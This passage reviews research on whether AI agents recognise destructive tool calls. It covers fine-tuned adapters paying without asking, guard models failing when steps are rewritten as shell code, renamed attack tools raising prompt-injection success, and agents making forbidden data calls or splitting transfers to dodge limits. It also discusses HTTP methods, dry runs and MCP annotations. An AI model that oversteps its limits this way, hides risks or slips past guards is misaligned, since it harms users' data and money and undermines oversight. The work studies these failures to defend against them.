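The models in the experiment have at most about four billion parameters, and the results show no trend that could be extended to larger models. After the same training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model made 45 unconfirmed calls in the shop, Falcon3-3B made 39, Phi-4-mini made 6 and Qwen3-4B made 24. The tasks were also simpler than real work. The best solutions in the office needed about two calls, the requests came from templates, and there was only one unfamiliar domain. No replication by another group is available.

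The base model is probably a better guide to frontier models than the adapters are because, like commercial frontier models, it was trained broadly. It asked before most irreversible actions in the shop without having seen any EffectWorld examples. The result is therefore mainly a warning to people who fine-tune a model for their own tools. A firm that trains a small model on its calendar and later connects it to a payment service could repeat the failure, and its calendar tests would not reveal the problem.

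Some frontier training does target particular situations, though. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered user edits. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex by reinforcement learning with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's new evaluation measures whether the model preserves a user's changes. Its example commands are all shell or git commands, so success on it would not show how the model treats an unfamiliar API. Lv and colleagues got better results with reinforcement learning, which is mildly encouraging here, but their model was much smaller.

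*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on when an agent should act and when it should ask. In one part, three of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) had to follow an explicit written rule, and they applied it almost perfectly. This part included 17 decisions in retail tasks with working tools, all of which they made correctly, without attempting any unauthorised action. The EffectWorld adapters also had a written rule but paid at the checkout without asking, so these results show that not all models do this with retail tools. The comparison is limited, however, because the 17 decisions were isolated rather than part of complete shopping tasks, and the three models had not just been trained on office tools.

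Pochampally tested the larger models without an explicit rule. They first judged whether a proposed action should go ahead, and then got the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model was less likely to stop and ask when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the two settings differ in several ways. In the tasks, the models had to construct the action themselves and nobody mentioned permission.

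It does show why asking a model about a call is a poor substitute for watching it make the call. In the judgment setting, every model was less willing to act when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, so these models can take irreversibility into account when someone presents the action to them. EffectWorld, by contrast, records what the models did in the shop but doesn't report asking the adapters whether placing an order is irreversible. The trained Qwen3-4B may have been able to recognize that its orders spent the user's money.

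## The same action under another name or in another form

Deleting a volume has the same effect whether the request is a structured call, a line of Python or a `curl` command. A judgement about what an action does should therefore stay the same however the action is written. Kovalenko and Redchych could not isolate the effect of tool names in EffectWorld, but other researchers have kept the action the same and changed only its name, form or surrounding description.

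Most of these tests measure whether a model resists a harmful request or an attack. The warning sign is then usually in the user's request or in an instruction planted in a document, rather than in the tool. An agent about to overwrite a field in 12,000 contact records gets no such warning, so a model could do well on such tests and still miss this kind of mistake.

### One step as a structured call, as Python and as a shell command

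Some applications place a guard between the agent and its tools, a separate model that reads each step the agent proposes and approves or blocks it. Developers usually train and test guards on structured calls, which give the tool's name and arguments in JSON. Coding agents, however, often use one or two general tools that run whatever code the agent writes. A hotel booking may then reach the guard as a string of code passed to a tool named `execute_bash` instead of as a call to `reserve_hotel`.

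In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took 1,938 recorded agent steps from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, instructions planted in material the agent reads are meant to hijack an innocent task. In AgentHarm, the user's own request is often malicious. A program rewrote each step as Python and as a shell command, and kept a rewrite only if parsing it recovered exactly the same tool and arguments. The request, the history and the "safe" or "unsafe" label stayed the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran placebo versions, such as the original step with one extra space, to measure random variation.

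The paper counts eleven guards, but one of them is Gemini 3.8 Flash run a second time without the user's request. Five are small models built specially to guard agents, and the rest are general models prompted to do the job. These are the AgentDojo results for the two frontier models and the five specialized guards, with changes in percentage points:

| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, structured call | Change in shell form | Unsafe steps blocked, structured call | Change in shell form |
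|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 98% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | 99% | +0.3 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 99% | 0.0 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | 88% | +6.6 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | 91% | +6.2 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | 31% | +34.9 |

Four of the five specialized guards became much more likely to block harmless steps when the steps were in shell form. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of 868 harmless steps and newly missed only three unsafe ones. It had become worse at telling the two apart, not just more cautious. Safiron blocked about 66% of unsafe steps and 63% of harmless ones, so its verdict gave almost no information about whether a step was safe. Python had a smaller effect, raising the share of harmless steps that TS-Guard blocked by 5.3 points. Neither frontier model's error rates changed by more than 3.4 points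 on either benchmark.

The paper does not establish why the four guards failed. They may have seen too few steps written as code and treated the unfamiliar form as a sign of danger. That would not by itself explain why StepGuard stayed stable, since both it and TS-Guard were trained on structured calls. StepGuard's training data also contrasted different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to judge the action itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the property that matters. TS-Guard's false positives rose by 37.8 points even on the benchmark the paper calls its home, so familiar tasks did not prevent the failure. ShieldAgent, AgentDoG and Safiron normally judge whole plans or action histories and did poorly here from the start, so their results are better evidence of instability than of how well they do their usual work.

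Blocking a harmless step doesn't destroy anything, but frequent false alarms can lead people to switch a guard off or approve its warnings without reading them.

In this experiment, a parser of about forty lines fixes the problem by turning the code back into a structured call before the guard sees it. The guard then returns its original verdict. This works because the researchers' program wrote the code in a reversible style. The researchers don't offer the parser as a defence for code that agents write freely. The rewritten steps also kept the original tool and argument names and were much tidier than the `curl` command at PocketOS.

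A fourth version comes closer to testing the effect of a tool's name. It replaced the call with a sentence that contained every argument value but not the name. Among the guards that could read it, verdicts changed by at most 3 points more than under the placebo. The sentence still stated the action in plain English, though, so the guards did not have to infer a hidden effect.

The guards also relied on the agent's explanation of its step. When the researchers removed the explanation, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fewer harmless AgentDojo steps (down 3.2 points), while AgentDoG blocked more (up 11.9 points). This reliance could be a weakness when the agent makes an innocent mistake. An agent that mistakes a call for an update to one supplier's contacts will describe it that way, and a guard that relies on the description will repeat the error.

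### The format of the tool definition

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed how the tool definition was written but not the call. They had a model judge whether a request was safe before the agent could act on it. The model saw the available tools either in the usual JSON format or as plain text with the same names, functions and argument meanings. Across four models, the average refusal rate on 176 harmful AgentHarm requests was 45.0% with JSON and 70.6% with plain text.

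Most of this difference comes from two small models. Llama 3.1-8B went from 6.2% to 72.2% and Qwen3-8B from 36.9% to 73.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash gained only 9 points. GPT-5.4-mini refused fewer harmful requests with plain text (57.4%, down from 66.4%), but it handled more requests correctly overall because it also refused fewer harmless ones. As with the guards, the form mattered less for the most capable models in the test.

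The researchers then measured how well an internal signal linked to refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama scored 0.740 with JSON definitions and 0.885 with plain text. When they kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, Llama's score rose slightly to 0.776, so losing the meaning of the tools did not make the separation worse. The other two models' scores changed little.

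That result makes sense for a harmful request, because the harm is clear from the user's words. It can't apply to a harmless task that uses a destructive tool. If the definition of `update_contacts` consisted of invented words, no model could tell from it that the tool overwrites data. Rewriting definitions as plain text might make agents refuse more harmful requests without helping them recognize destructive calls.

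### Neutral names for attack tools

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, tested the effect of tool names. They used Agent Security Bench, which offers the agent a malicious tool and plants an instruction to use it. Many of these tools have names that reveal their purpose, such as `DNSPoisoning`, an attack that sends internet traffic to the wrong address. The researchers gave 32 of the 36 tools names without threat words (`DNSPoisoning` became `DNSConfiguration`) and kept the task, the harmful action and the scoring the same.

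An attack counted as successful if the agent called the tool and never refused. The success rate rose from 36.67% to 48.34% on GPT-5-mini and from 20.85% to 34.06% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% intervals for these increases were 4.4 to 19.1 points and 6.3 to 21.1 points, respectively, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Neither small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the names nor rewriting the descriptions alone had a clear effect on the success rate.

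These figures don't prove that the models were reacting to alarming words because, as Karamchandani and colleagues warn, the wording and the form of the names changed together. The new names were shorter on average, and nobody had independently checked that they still meant the same thing. Configuring DNS is ordinary administrative work, so a model that accepted the new name may have sensibly concluded that the tool did something else. The researchers tried to build a stricter set of neutral names with a similar length and structure. They found candidates for 30 tools, but only 10 passed a blind check that the name still described the tool's function, so they dropped the test.

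The reverse experiment used a second benchmark, MCPTox, which hides a malicious instruction in the description of a tool whose name is usually neutral. Giving these tools explicitly threatening names lowered attack success on GPT-5-mini from 32.02% to 21.02%. But longer neutral names, matched to the threatening ones in length and style, lowered it by 8.54 points, so most of the effect on this model didn't depend on the threat. The matched neutral names made little difference to Haiku 4.5. It did somewhat better with the threatening ones, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

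Names don't always have much effect either. In AgentDojo, where attacks misuse ordinary tools, adding threat words to the tool an attack needed changed the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini by only half a percentage point.

Attack success rates show that renaming a tool can change whether a model uses it, so a model that calls a tool named `sync` or `update_contacts` may not understand the call's effect. These rates don't measure how often an agent overlooks data loss in a benign task.

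### Warnings that models read and ignored

A model shouldn't have to guess whether a tool is risky when the description clearly says so. *RRTL* (Liu, Cui and Zhang, 2025) tested whether seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, would avoid tools whose descriptions explicitly stated a safety risk. Each model got 55 requests, every request came with at least one such tool, and avoiding it counted as success.

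| Model | Failure rate despite the warning |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3.64% |
| o1-mini | 14.55% |
| o3-mini | 14.55% |
| OpenAI o1 | 16.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.91% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 60.00% |
| QwQ-32B | 61.82% |

Human participants in the earlier study that supplied the test made almost no mistakes. The models are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The spread between models is more useful. With the same warnings, one model failed twice and another 34 times, so a label in the definition helps only to the extent that the model acts on it.

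RRTL also tested tools with misleading names but unchanged functions and parameters. Failure rates ranged from 12.73% for o1-preview to 80% for Kimi k1.5. OpenAI's models tended to notice that something was odd, then answer from their own knowledge or use a different tool. That is reasonable when the task is to answer a question, but an agent asked to change a customer's record can't do it from memory, so it would have to stop and ask.

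An agent can also avoid a risky tool without telling the user about the risk. In a separate test with potentially unsafe tools, 94.29% of o1-preview's final answers did not disclose whether it had used the tool or did not mention the risk. o1-preview mostly answered from its own knowledge and left the tool out, so "deception", Liu and colleagues' term for these omissions, is too strong for many of the cases. But for most of the models, about half of the omissions were answers that mentioned the tool but not its risk. If an agent treated a deletion tool this way, the user would have no reason to object.

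### Refusing in words and acting through a tool

A model can refuse in its text or by not calling the tool, and it doesn't always do both. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured both kinds of refusal in 17,420 runs with six models. The tasks came from regulated settings such as finance, education and drug research. Most requests used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get the model to break its rules, and the forbidden action was usually fetching protected data. The tool descriptions said that the tools gave access to sensitive data, so the models didn't have to infer this from the tools' names.

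Every model sometimes refused in its final answer after making the forbidden call. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. A system prompt that told the models to check authorization first reduced the number of such cases, but 219 remained across the six models.

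Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the benchmark scores the last message, which the model writes after the tools have run. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that a model may have fetched the data, realized what it was and declined to pass it on. A late refusal still gives some protection to private data, but none against a deletion that has already happened.

The study also shows that a model can look careful because it does little. With the ordinary system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, versus 21 to 33% for the other five models, but it called no tool in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the rate for each of the six models was only 11 to 24%. One version of Falcon3-3B had also looked safe in EffectWorld's shop because it did little.

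Recognizing an attack often didn't stop the model. A keyword search of 254 runs in which Claude made a forbidden call found 222 in which it had identified the attack in its reasoning, though this count is exploratory. In one of these runs, the model noted the jailbreak and said it would not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys because it expected the tools' own access controls to stop anything improper. A control did block the calls in that run, but none did at PocketOS.

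Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training shapes what models write more than which tools they call, though their experiment can't confirm this. They also propose that tool definitions declare whether an action is reversible, but leave open whether this would make models behave more safely.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, made a similar comparison without jailbreaks. They asked two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to transfer money, with a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama never broke the rules in its answers, and Mistral did so in up to 18% of answers to some kinds of request. The abstract says that both complied perfectly, but the paper's own figures for Mistral contradict this. With a working transfer tool, Llama broke the limit or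 tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model refused to send $2,000 when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had the transfer tool.

This agrees with the gap between judging and acting in DelegationBench, and it is closer to ordinary work than a jailbreak is. But the models were given the limit in writing and only had to apply it, whereas nobody tells an agent in advance that an empty filter will select every contact.

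### Innocent tasks in different words

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for harmless rewordings of ordinary tasks that make computer-use agents, which operate a computer on the user's behalf, do damage. In one set of rewordings that led to damage, 31 (35.6%) asked for a tidy result, with phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version". Agents responded by deleting the originals, overwriting source files or choosing a synchronization option that erases anything missing from the other copy. In spreadsheets, similar wording led them to drop rows or replace values in the only copy. Because the paper set out to find failures, the 35.6% is a share of the failures it found and does not measure how often agents fail in normal use.

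Here the user's wording changed what the agent did, although no user had asked to lose anything. A person might also read "only the final version" as permission to delete drafts. The agents had to notice that tidying the folder their way would destroy material the user might still need, and then choose another way or ask.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems. Writing over or into files accounted for 44% of the harmful operations, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. Of the reports that showed whether the data could be recovered, 40% involved permanent total or partial loss. The paper concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognize what a tool call will do to files. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents do recognize these effects. Still, file operations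 are among the best-documented operations available to agents, so unfamiliar tools can't explain all of these failures.

OpenAI's shell and git examples for GPT-5.3-Codex don't show whether an agent's caution survives a change of tool either. To find out, researchers would have to keep an innocent task fixed and vary the tool, much as Demirkiran and Ernstberger varied the form of each step for their guards. They could ask an agent to update the bankrupt supplier's contacts through `update_contacts`, through the same function under a name that mentions overwriting, and through a line of code. They should then measure how often the agent counts the matching records before making the call.

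## HTTP methods and dry runs: older signals of what a call will do

Web services could signal what a call would do long before agents existed. Every request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most web services use, carries a method, a single word such as GET or DELETE. A program can read the method without knowing anything else about the service, so the method could give an agent a first clue about an unfamiliar API. The current definitions, in the internet standard RFC 9110, Fielding's *HTTP Semantics* (2022), rely on two properties, safety and idempotence.

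### What each method promises

An HTTP method is safe if the client, the program that sends the request, asks only to read and doesn't expect to change anything. The server may still log the visit, as it usually does, or charge an advertiser when an advertisement is opened, but the request counts as safe because safety describes only what the client asks for. Distinguishing safe methods from unsafe ones lets search engines' crawlers follow links and browsers load pages in advance with little risk of harm. The HTTP standard also recommends that programs tell users about an unsafe action before requesting it, which is an early form of the approval prompt.

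A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further intended effect. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the client can repeat an idempotent request, but it shouldn't automatically repeat a POST, because the server may already have acted on the first one, for example by placing an order.

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current contents of a record or page | Yes | Yes |
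| HEAD | Information about a record without its contents | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replacement of a record with the version sent | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Removal of a record | No | Yes |
| POST | Whatever processing that address provides | Not promised | Not promised |

IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) marks DELETE as idempotent but not safe. The first request deletes data, but a retry can also be harmful. If an agent deletes an invoice and a colleague then stores a new one at the same address, a retry deletes the new invoice too. An earlier version of the HTTP standard, Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, warned that a sequence of idempotent requests may not be idempotent as a whole.

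A client can't tell from a DELETE request whether the data can be recovered. Under the current HTTP standard, DELETE removes the connection between an address and what it leads to, and the server may keep or destroy the stored data.

The danger of PUT is easier to miss because it can erase fields that the request leaves out. Suppose a contact record holds a name, a phone number, a status and a "do not contact" flag. An agent that wants to change the status sends a PUT with only the name and the new status. If the server stores exactly what it receives, the phone number and the flag disappear. OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, explains in its guidelines for API designers that a PUT must include the unchanged fields too, while another method, PATCH, accepts a partial record. HTTP leaves the handling of an incomplete PUT to the server, so some servers may reject it or keep the missing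 fields.

An agent can reduce the risk of a PUT by reading the whole record, changing one field and sending everything back. Many servers supply a version tag, called an ETag, with each record. If the agent makes its PUT conditional on that tag, the server rejects the request when the record has changed since the agent read it. This prevents the agent from overwriting someone else's edit, but the PUT can still erase fields the agent forgot to include.

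### Google Web Accelerator follows the delete links

In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a free program that made browsing faster, partly by fetching pages before the user asked for them. Search Engine Watch's *New Google Software Attempts to Speed Up Your Web Browsing Experience* reported that the program chose these pages partly from mouse movements and overall traffic to sites. It ran on the user's computer, so it could reach pages the user had logged in to see.

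Within days, customers of Backpack, an online organiser made by 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. 37signals blamed the accelerator in a post on its blog, *Google Web Accelerator* (Signal v. Noise, 2005). Some web applications had put actions such as "delete this" behind ordinary links, which browsers open with GET. When the accelerator fetched such a link, the application carried out the deletion. JavaScript prompts such as "Are you sure?" didn't help, because they appeared only when someone clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the address directly.

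A commenter on the post reported losing important sales leads from his company's database the same way. Another couldn't use webmail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

It is unclear how often this happened. The post describes the accelerator as "essentially clicking every link", but readers who tried it got different results. One saw it fetch only links that a page had marked for prefetching, and another saw it fetch a link only after the cursor had hovered over it for about half a second. A third opened administration pages with delete links and lost nothing. One commenter suspected instead that the accelerator had shown people stored copies of other users' pages, and that they had clicked "delete" on them. 37signals didn't publish logs linking particular deletions to particular fetches, so the accounts are better evidence that the problem existed than of how common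 it was.

### Who was at fault

Under the standard in force in 2005, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything other than retrieve information. The earlier HTTP/1.0 text, as given in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, used the firmer "should never". On this reading, the developers who had put deletions behind links were at fault. Lefkowitz took that view in *Google Web Accelerator == Pitiless Enforcer of Web Design Patterns*, although he called Google's assumption about GET naive.

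The developers defended themselves by pointing to the wording "SHOULD NOT", which in internet standards allows exceptions when someone has a good reason and has considered the consequences. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, first argued that hiding the delete links behind a login was an acceptable compromise. He changed his mind after readers pointed out that a malicious website could make a logged-in user's browser request the same links. That objection seems decisive, because it applied before Google released anything. Willison learned the same evening that changing the links to POST doesn't fully solve the problem, because a malicious page can trigger a POST too.

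Heinemeier Hansson, in *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, compared the program to a faulty car. He worked at 37signals and had an interest in blaming Google, but the programmer Bicking also thought Google should have designed for the web as it was. HTML, the language of web pages, had encouraged the bad practice of using links for actions that change data. A link took one short line and always sent a GET, whereas a POST needed a form or a script, and plain HTML had no way to send a DELETE. Commenters on Heinemeier Hansson's post did recall earlier warnings, when search engine crawlers had undone edits in Instiki, a wiki program whose "revert" links also used GET.

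Each company could defend its own software, but the combination deleted users' data. Under the older standard, the users couldn't be held accountable for the deletions because they hadn't requested them, but that didn't bring back their pages. They couldn't see which method a link used, and they had no reason to expect that software marketed for speed would act on links they hadn't clicked.

The current standard is stricter. If an address such as `page?do=delete` performs an unsafe action, the site owner must block that action when a request uses a safe method. But MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that a web server can't enforce this by itself, because only the application's code determines what a GET does.

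The first fixes targeted the accelerator more than the links. 37signals blocked requests with a header marking them as prefetches. The accelerator returned in October, and inforequest (2005) reported in *Google Web Accelerator*, a message to a WordPress developers' mailing list, that the program no longer identified its prefetches, which would have defeated the block. In the same discussion, Prodoehl (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, quoted a description of the program as skipping encrypted pages and addresses that contain a question mark. Such a rule would stop the accelerator from fetching `page?do=delete` but not `page/7/delete`.

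The project-management program Trac adopted a sturdier policy, though its developers don't connect it with the accelerator. Trac required every change to use POST, and the server, rather than a script in the browser, had to ask for confirmation before deleting wiki pages and attachments. A program that only follows links would never get past that confirmation, but an agent that can fill in forms could.

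### When every request is a POST

An agent today often can't learn much from the method, even when developers follow the standard. Many services, including Railway, use GraphQL. A GraphQL service usually has one address, and clients commonly send both reads and changes to it by POST. A security program that checks only the method and address can't distinguish searching for a customer from deleting one.

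GraphQL distinguishes reads from changes in the request body rather than through the HTTP method, calling a read a "query" and a change a "mutation". A host that inspects the body can use these labels, provided the service doesn't make changes through queries. But adding a comment and Railway's `volumeDelete` are both mutations, so the agent still has to rely on names and descriptions to tell a harmless change from a destructive one.

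The same thing happens without GraphQL. OpenStack's interface for managing virtual servers has an address ending in `/action` that accepts many commands by POST. One command reboots a server, and another, `rebuild`, replaces the contents of its main disk with a fresh system image. Both requests use the same method and address, and the command is named in the body.

A read can also look dangerous, because developers use POST for long or complicated searches that may not fit into a web address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) note in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that nobody can then tell from the request that it only reads, unless they know the particular service. Their QUERY method lets a client send a search in the body and declare it safe and idempotent. If services adopt it, a host could let these searches run without asking anyone. However, the standard became official only in June 2026, and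 a server could still change data when it receives a QUERY. The standard's examples include SQL, which can also delete records, and a server that accepted a deletion in a QUERY would repeat the mistake made with the delete links.

An agent that uses ready-made tools may not see the HTTP method. For example, it might call `update_contacts`, and the program behind the tool chooses between PUT, PATCH and POST. The Model Context Protocol's tool annotations can supply similar labels, but somebody has to write them.

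### Asking the server to rehearse

An HTTP method indicates how a whole class of requests should behave. To test one particular request, a caller can use a dry run, which asks the server to process the request without carrying it out. Services differ a lot in how much processing they do during a dry run.

The `DryRun` option in Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual servers, only checks whether the caller has permission. If the real request would have been allowed, it returns an error named `DryRunOperation`. An agent has to know that this error means the check passed. The check wouldn't have helped in a case like PocketOS, where the token did have permission.

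Google's design guidelines for its own APIs go further and describe an optional field, `validate_only`, which makes the service run the same permission checks and other validation as a real request. The dry run must fail if the real request would fail, and where possible it should return the same response. This catches a misspelled field or a missing record. It may not catch the empty filter in the `update_contacts` example, because the request is valid on that server. The agent would notice the problem only if the normal response includes the number of records changed.

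Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, comes closer to a full rehearsal. When a request includes `dryRun=All`, the server checks permissions, fills in default values, applies the installation's own policies and returns the object that it would have stored. It stops just before saving. An agent can compare the returned object with the present one and see which fields would change. This is a good test for overwriting. (The command-line program also has a client-side dry run, which mostly shows what it would send and doesn't put the request through the server's checks.)

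Even a server-side dry run doesn't show what happens after a change is saved, which is when Kubernetes does much of its work. Suppose an agent deletes an application's claim on a disk. Depending on the disk's settings, another part of the system may then delete the disk and all its data. The dry run shows only that the claim would be deleted, because it saves no change for the other part of the system to react to. The agent has to look up the disk's settings separately.

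Dry runs can also have side effects. Administrators can connect outside programs that check or modify requests to Kubernetes, and they must declare whether those programs have side effects. Kubernetes refuses a dry run that would call a program with declared side effects, unless the program can suppress them during dry runs. Kubernetes relies on the declaration, so if an administrator wrongly declares that a program has no side effects, a dry run could send a real message or change a record in another system.

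The worst case is a server that doesn't support dry runs and ignores the option. Many web services ignore parameters they don't recognize, so an agent that guesses at `dry_run=true` may carry out the deletion it meant to test. The developers of Kubernetes's command-line program wrote a check for this because older servers would have saved the changes from a dry run. An agent should use a dry run only if the tool's definition or documentation offers one. It can also try the option on a record it has just created, then read the record to check whether it changed.

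Finally, a dry run reflects the data at the moment of the test. If it reports 14 matching contacts and a colleague imports 3,000 more contacts before the real call, the same filter may select far more. For a single record, the agent can use an ETag to guard against changes made after the dry run. For a filter, saving the 14 identifiers and updating only those contacts would be safer.

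## The Model Context Protocol's four labels for tool behaviour

MCP's substitute for the HTTP method is the tool annotation, a label that a server's author may attach to a tool. Four annotations are yes-or-no statements about how the tool behaves, and a fifth, `title`, is a display name. The server sends the annotations with the rest of the tool definition, so the host can read them before the model makes any call.

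### Four questions and their defaults

The specification calls the labels "hints" because nothing guarantees that they are accurate. If an author leaves one out, a default applies.

| Label | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, might they be destructive, or does it only add things? | true |
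| `idempotentHint` | If it makes changes, can the host repeat a call with the same arguments without any further effect? | false |
| `openWorldHint` | Might the tool deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does? | true |

These questions paraphrase the draft schema that preceded the Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026. The final revision appears to have kept the annotations unchanged. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no change to them. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025), a guide by a developer of an MCP server for Kubernetes, reports in an October 2026 update that the fields and defaults are still the same.

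A host that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may change its environment, destroy data, have further effects when repeated, and interact with the outside world. Setting `destructiveHint: true` therefore adds no information for that host. A label is informative only when its value differs from the default, and every such value makes the tool look safer.

`destructiveHint` has no meaning on a read-only tool because the tool makes no changes. The schema needs to state this explicitly because `destructiveHint` defaults to true. Without the rule, a tool whose author set only `readOnlyHint` to true would count as both read-only and destructive. The same rule applies to `idempotentHint`.

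The schema contrasts "destructive updates" with "only additive updates" and gives no further definition. Overwriting a value isn't additive, so the accurate label for `update_contacts` is `destructiveHint: true`, even though the tool deletes no records. Sending an email adds a message and leaves existing data alone, so a tool's author could fairly set `destructiveHint` to false, but EffectWorld counted it as destructive because nobody can take an email back. A tool labelled false should therefore leave existing data intact, but its effects may still be impossible to undo.

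The Kubernetes server's `helm_uninstall` tool removes an installed application. Nuri labels it both destructive and idempotent, much as HTTP classes DELETE as idempotent but not safe.

`openWorldHint` leaves the most room for judgement. The schema gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as a closed one, and most business software falls between them. Nuri treats a Kubernetes cluster as open, but notes that OpenAI's rules for plugins don't count a private workspace as open merely because another company hosts it. The label matters for data loss mainly when a change affects people outside the system. In the contacts example, `update_contacts` arguably reaches the open world because of the farewell messages, but the database server's developer may not know that the mailing system exists.

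### Five tools on one server

MCP does not prescribe what a host does with each label. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, suggests that a host could skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn the user before running a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check the output of an open-world one for untrusted content.

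Suppose the firm with 12,000 contacts trusts its database server, and the server's author labelled four tools but forgot a fifth, `sync_contacts`. A host that followed the defaults and these suggestions would behave as follows:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_contacts` | true | no meaning | no meaning | false | Runs it without asking |
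| `create_contact` | false | false | false | false | Gives no warning about data loss; doesn't retry by itself, since that could create a duplicate |
| `update_contacts` | false | true | true | false | Warns and asks; may retry an approved call |
| `purge_contacts` | false | true | true | false | Warns and asks; may retry an approved call |
| `sync_contacts` | false (default) | true (default) | false (default) | true (default) | Warns and asks; doesn't retry by itself; treats the output as untrusted |

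The host might ask before `create_contact` too, because the specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call.

With these labels, the host would ask for approval before the call that marks all 12,000 contacts inactive. But it would give the same warning before correcting a single phone number, and someone who had approved fifty such corrections could easily approve the next call without checking the filter. `update_contacts` and `purge_contacts` also have identical labels, so the host can't use them to give a stronger warning before a purge.

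The unlabelled tool, `sync_contacts`, gets the most cautious treatment, although it might only read data. Missing labels mean the firm has to answer some unnecessary questions, but a wrong label can do more harm. If the author thinks of destruction as deletion and sets `destructiveHint` to false on `update_contacts`, the warning disappears.

A label can also go missing by accident. According to Nuri, version 1 of MCP's official Python library expects the spelling `readOnlyHint`. It accepts `read_only_hint` without an error but sends it as an unknown field, so the host treats the label as missing. The official Go library always sends `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, even if the author never set them. `readOnlyHint: false` from a server written in Go can therefore mean either that the author decided the tool makes changes or that the author never considered the question. Because the defaults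 are cautious, both mistakes make a tool look more dangerous than it may be, rather than safer.

### How a client should use a flag it can't trust

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic proposed tool annotations, which entered MCP in the revision of 26 March 2025. Hungerford and colleagues describe the disagreement during the proposal's review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client (the part of a host that talks to a server) could trust it. He asked how a client could use the flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer was stricter, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, but above all the labels that describe how a tool operates.

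As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server. The draft schema is closer to Hosmer's position, stating that clients should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

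A host that follows Hosmer's rule and ignores an untrusted server's labels falls back on the defaults and asks before every call. The only drawback is that it asks some questions it could have skipped. False labels are dangerous when they make a tool look safer than it is, so a host could act on `destructiveHint: true` even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome would be an unnecessary question. Spahr-Summers's objection therefore applies mainly to `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false`, the two labels that can make a host skip its question or warning.

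The harder problem is deciding which servers to trust. Hungerford and colleagues report that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. This test is crude because people install a server for what it can do and probably rarely check its labels. The server can also add tools later, and a host that trusts the whole server will trust the labels on those tools too.

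Even MCP's own example server was slow to adopt the labels. Only one of its 18 tools had any until May 2026, when the project accepted *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, a change by one of its maintainers, olaservo (2026). Developers who copied the example before then would have found little guidance on labelling their own tools.

### What hints can do, according to MCP's maintainers

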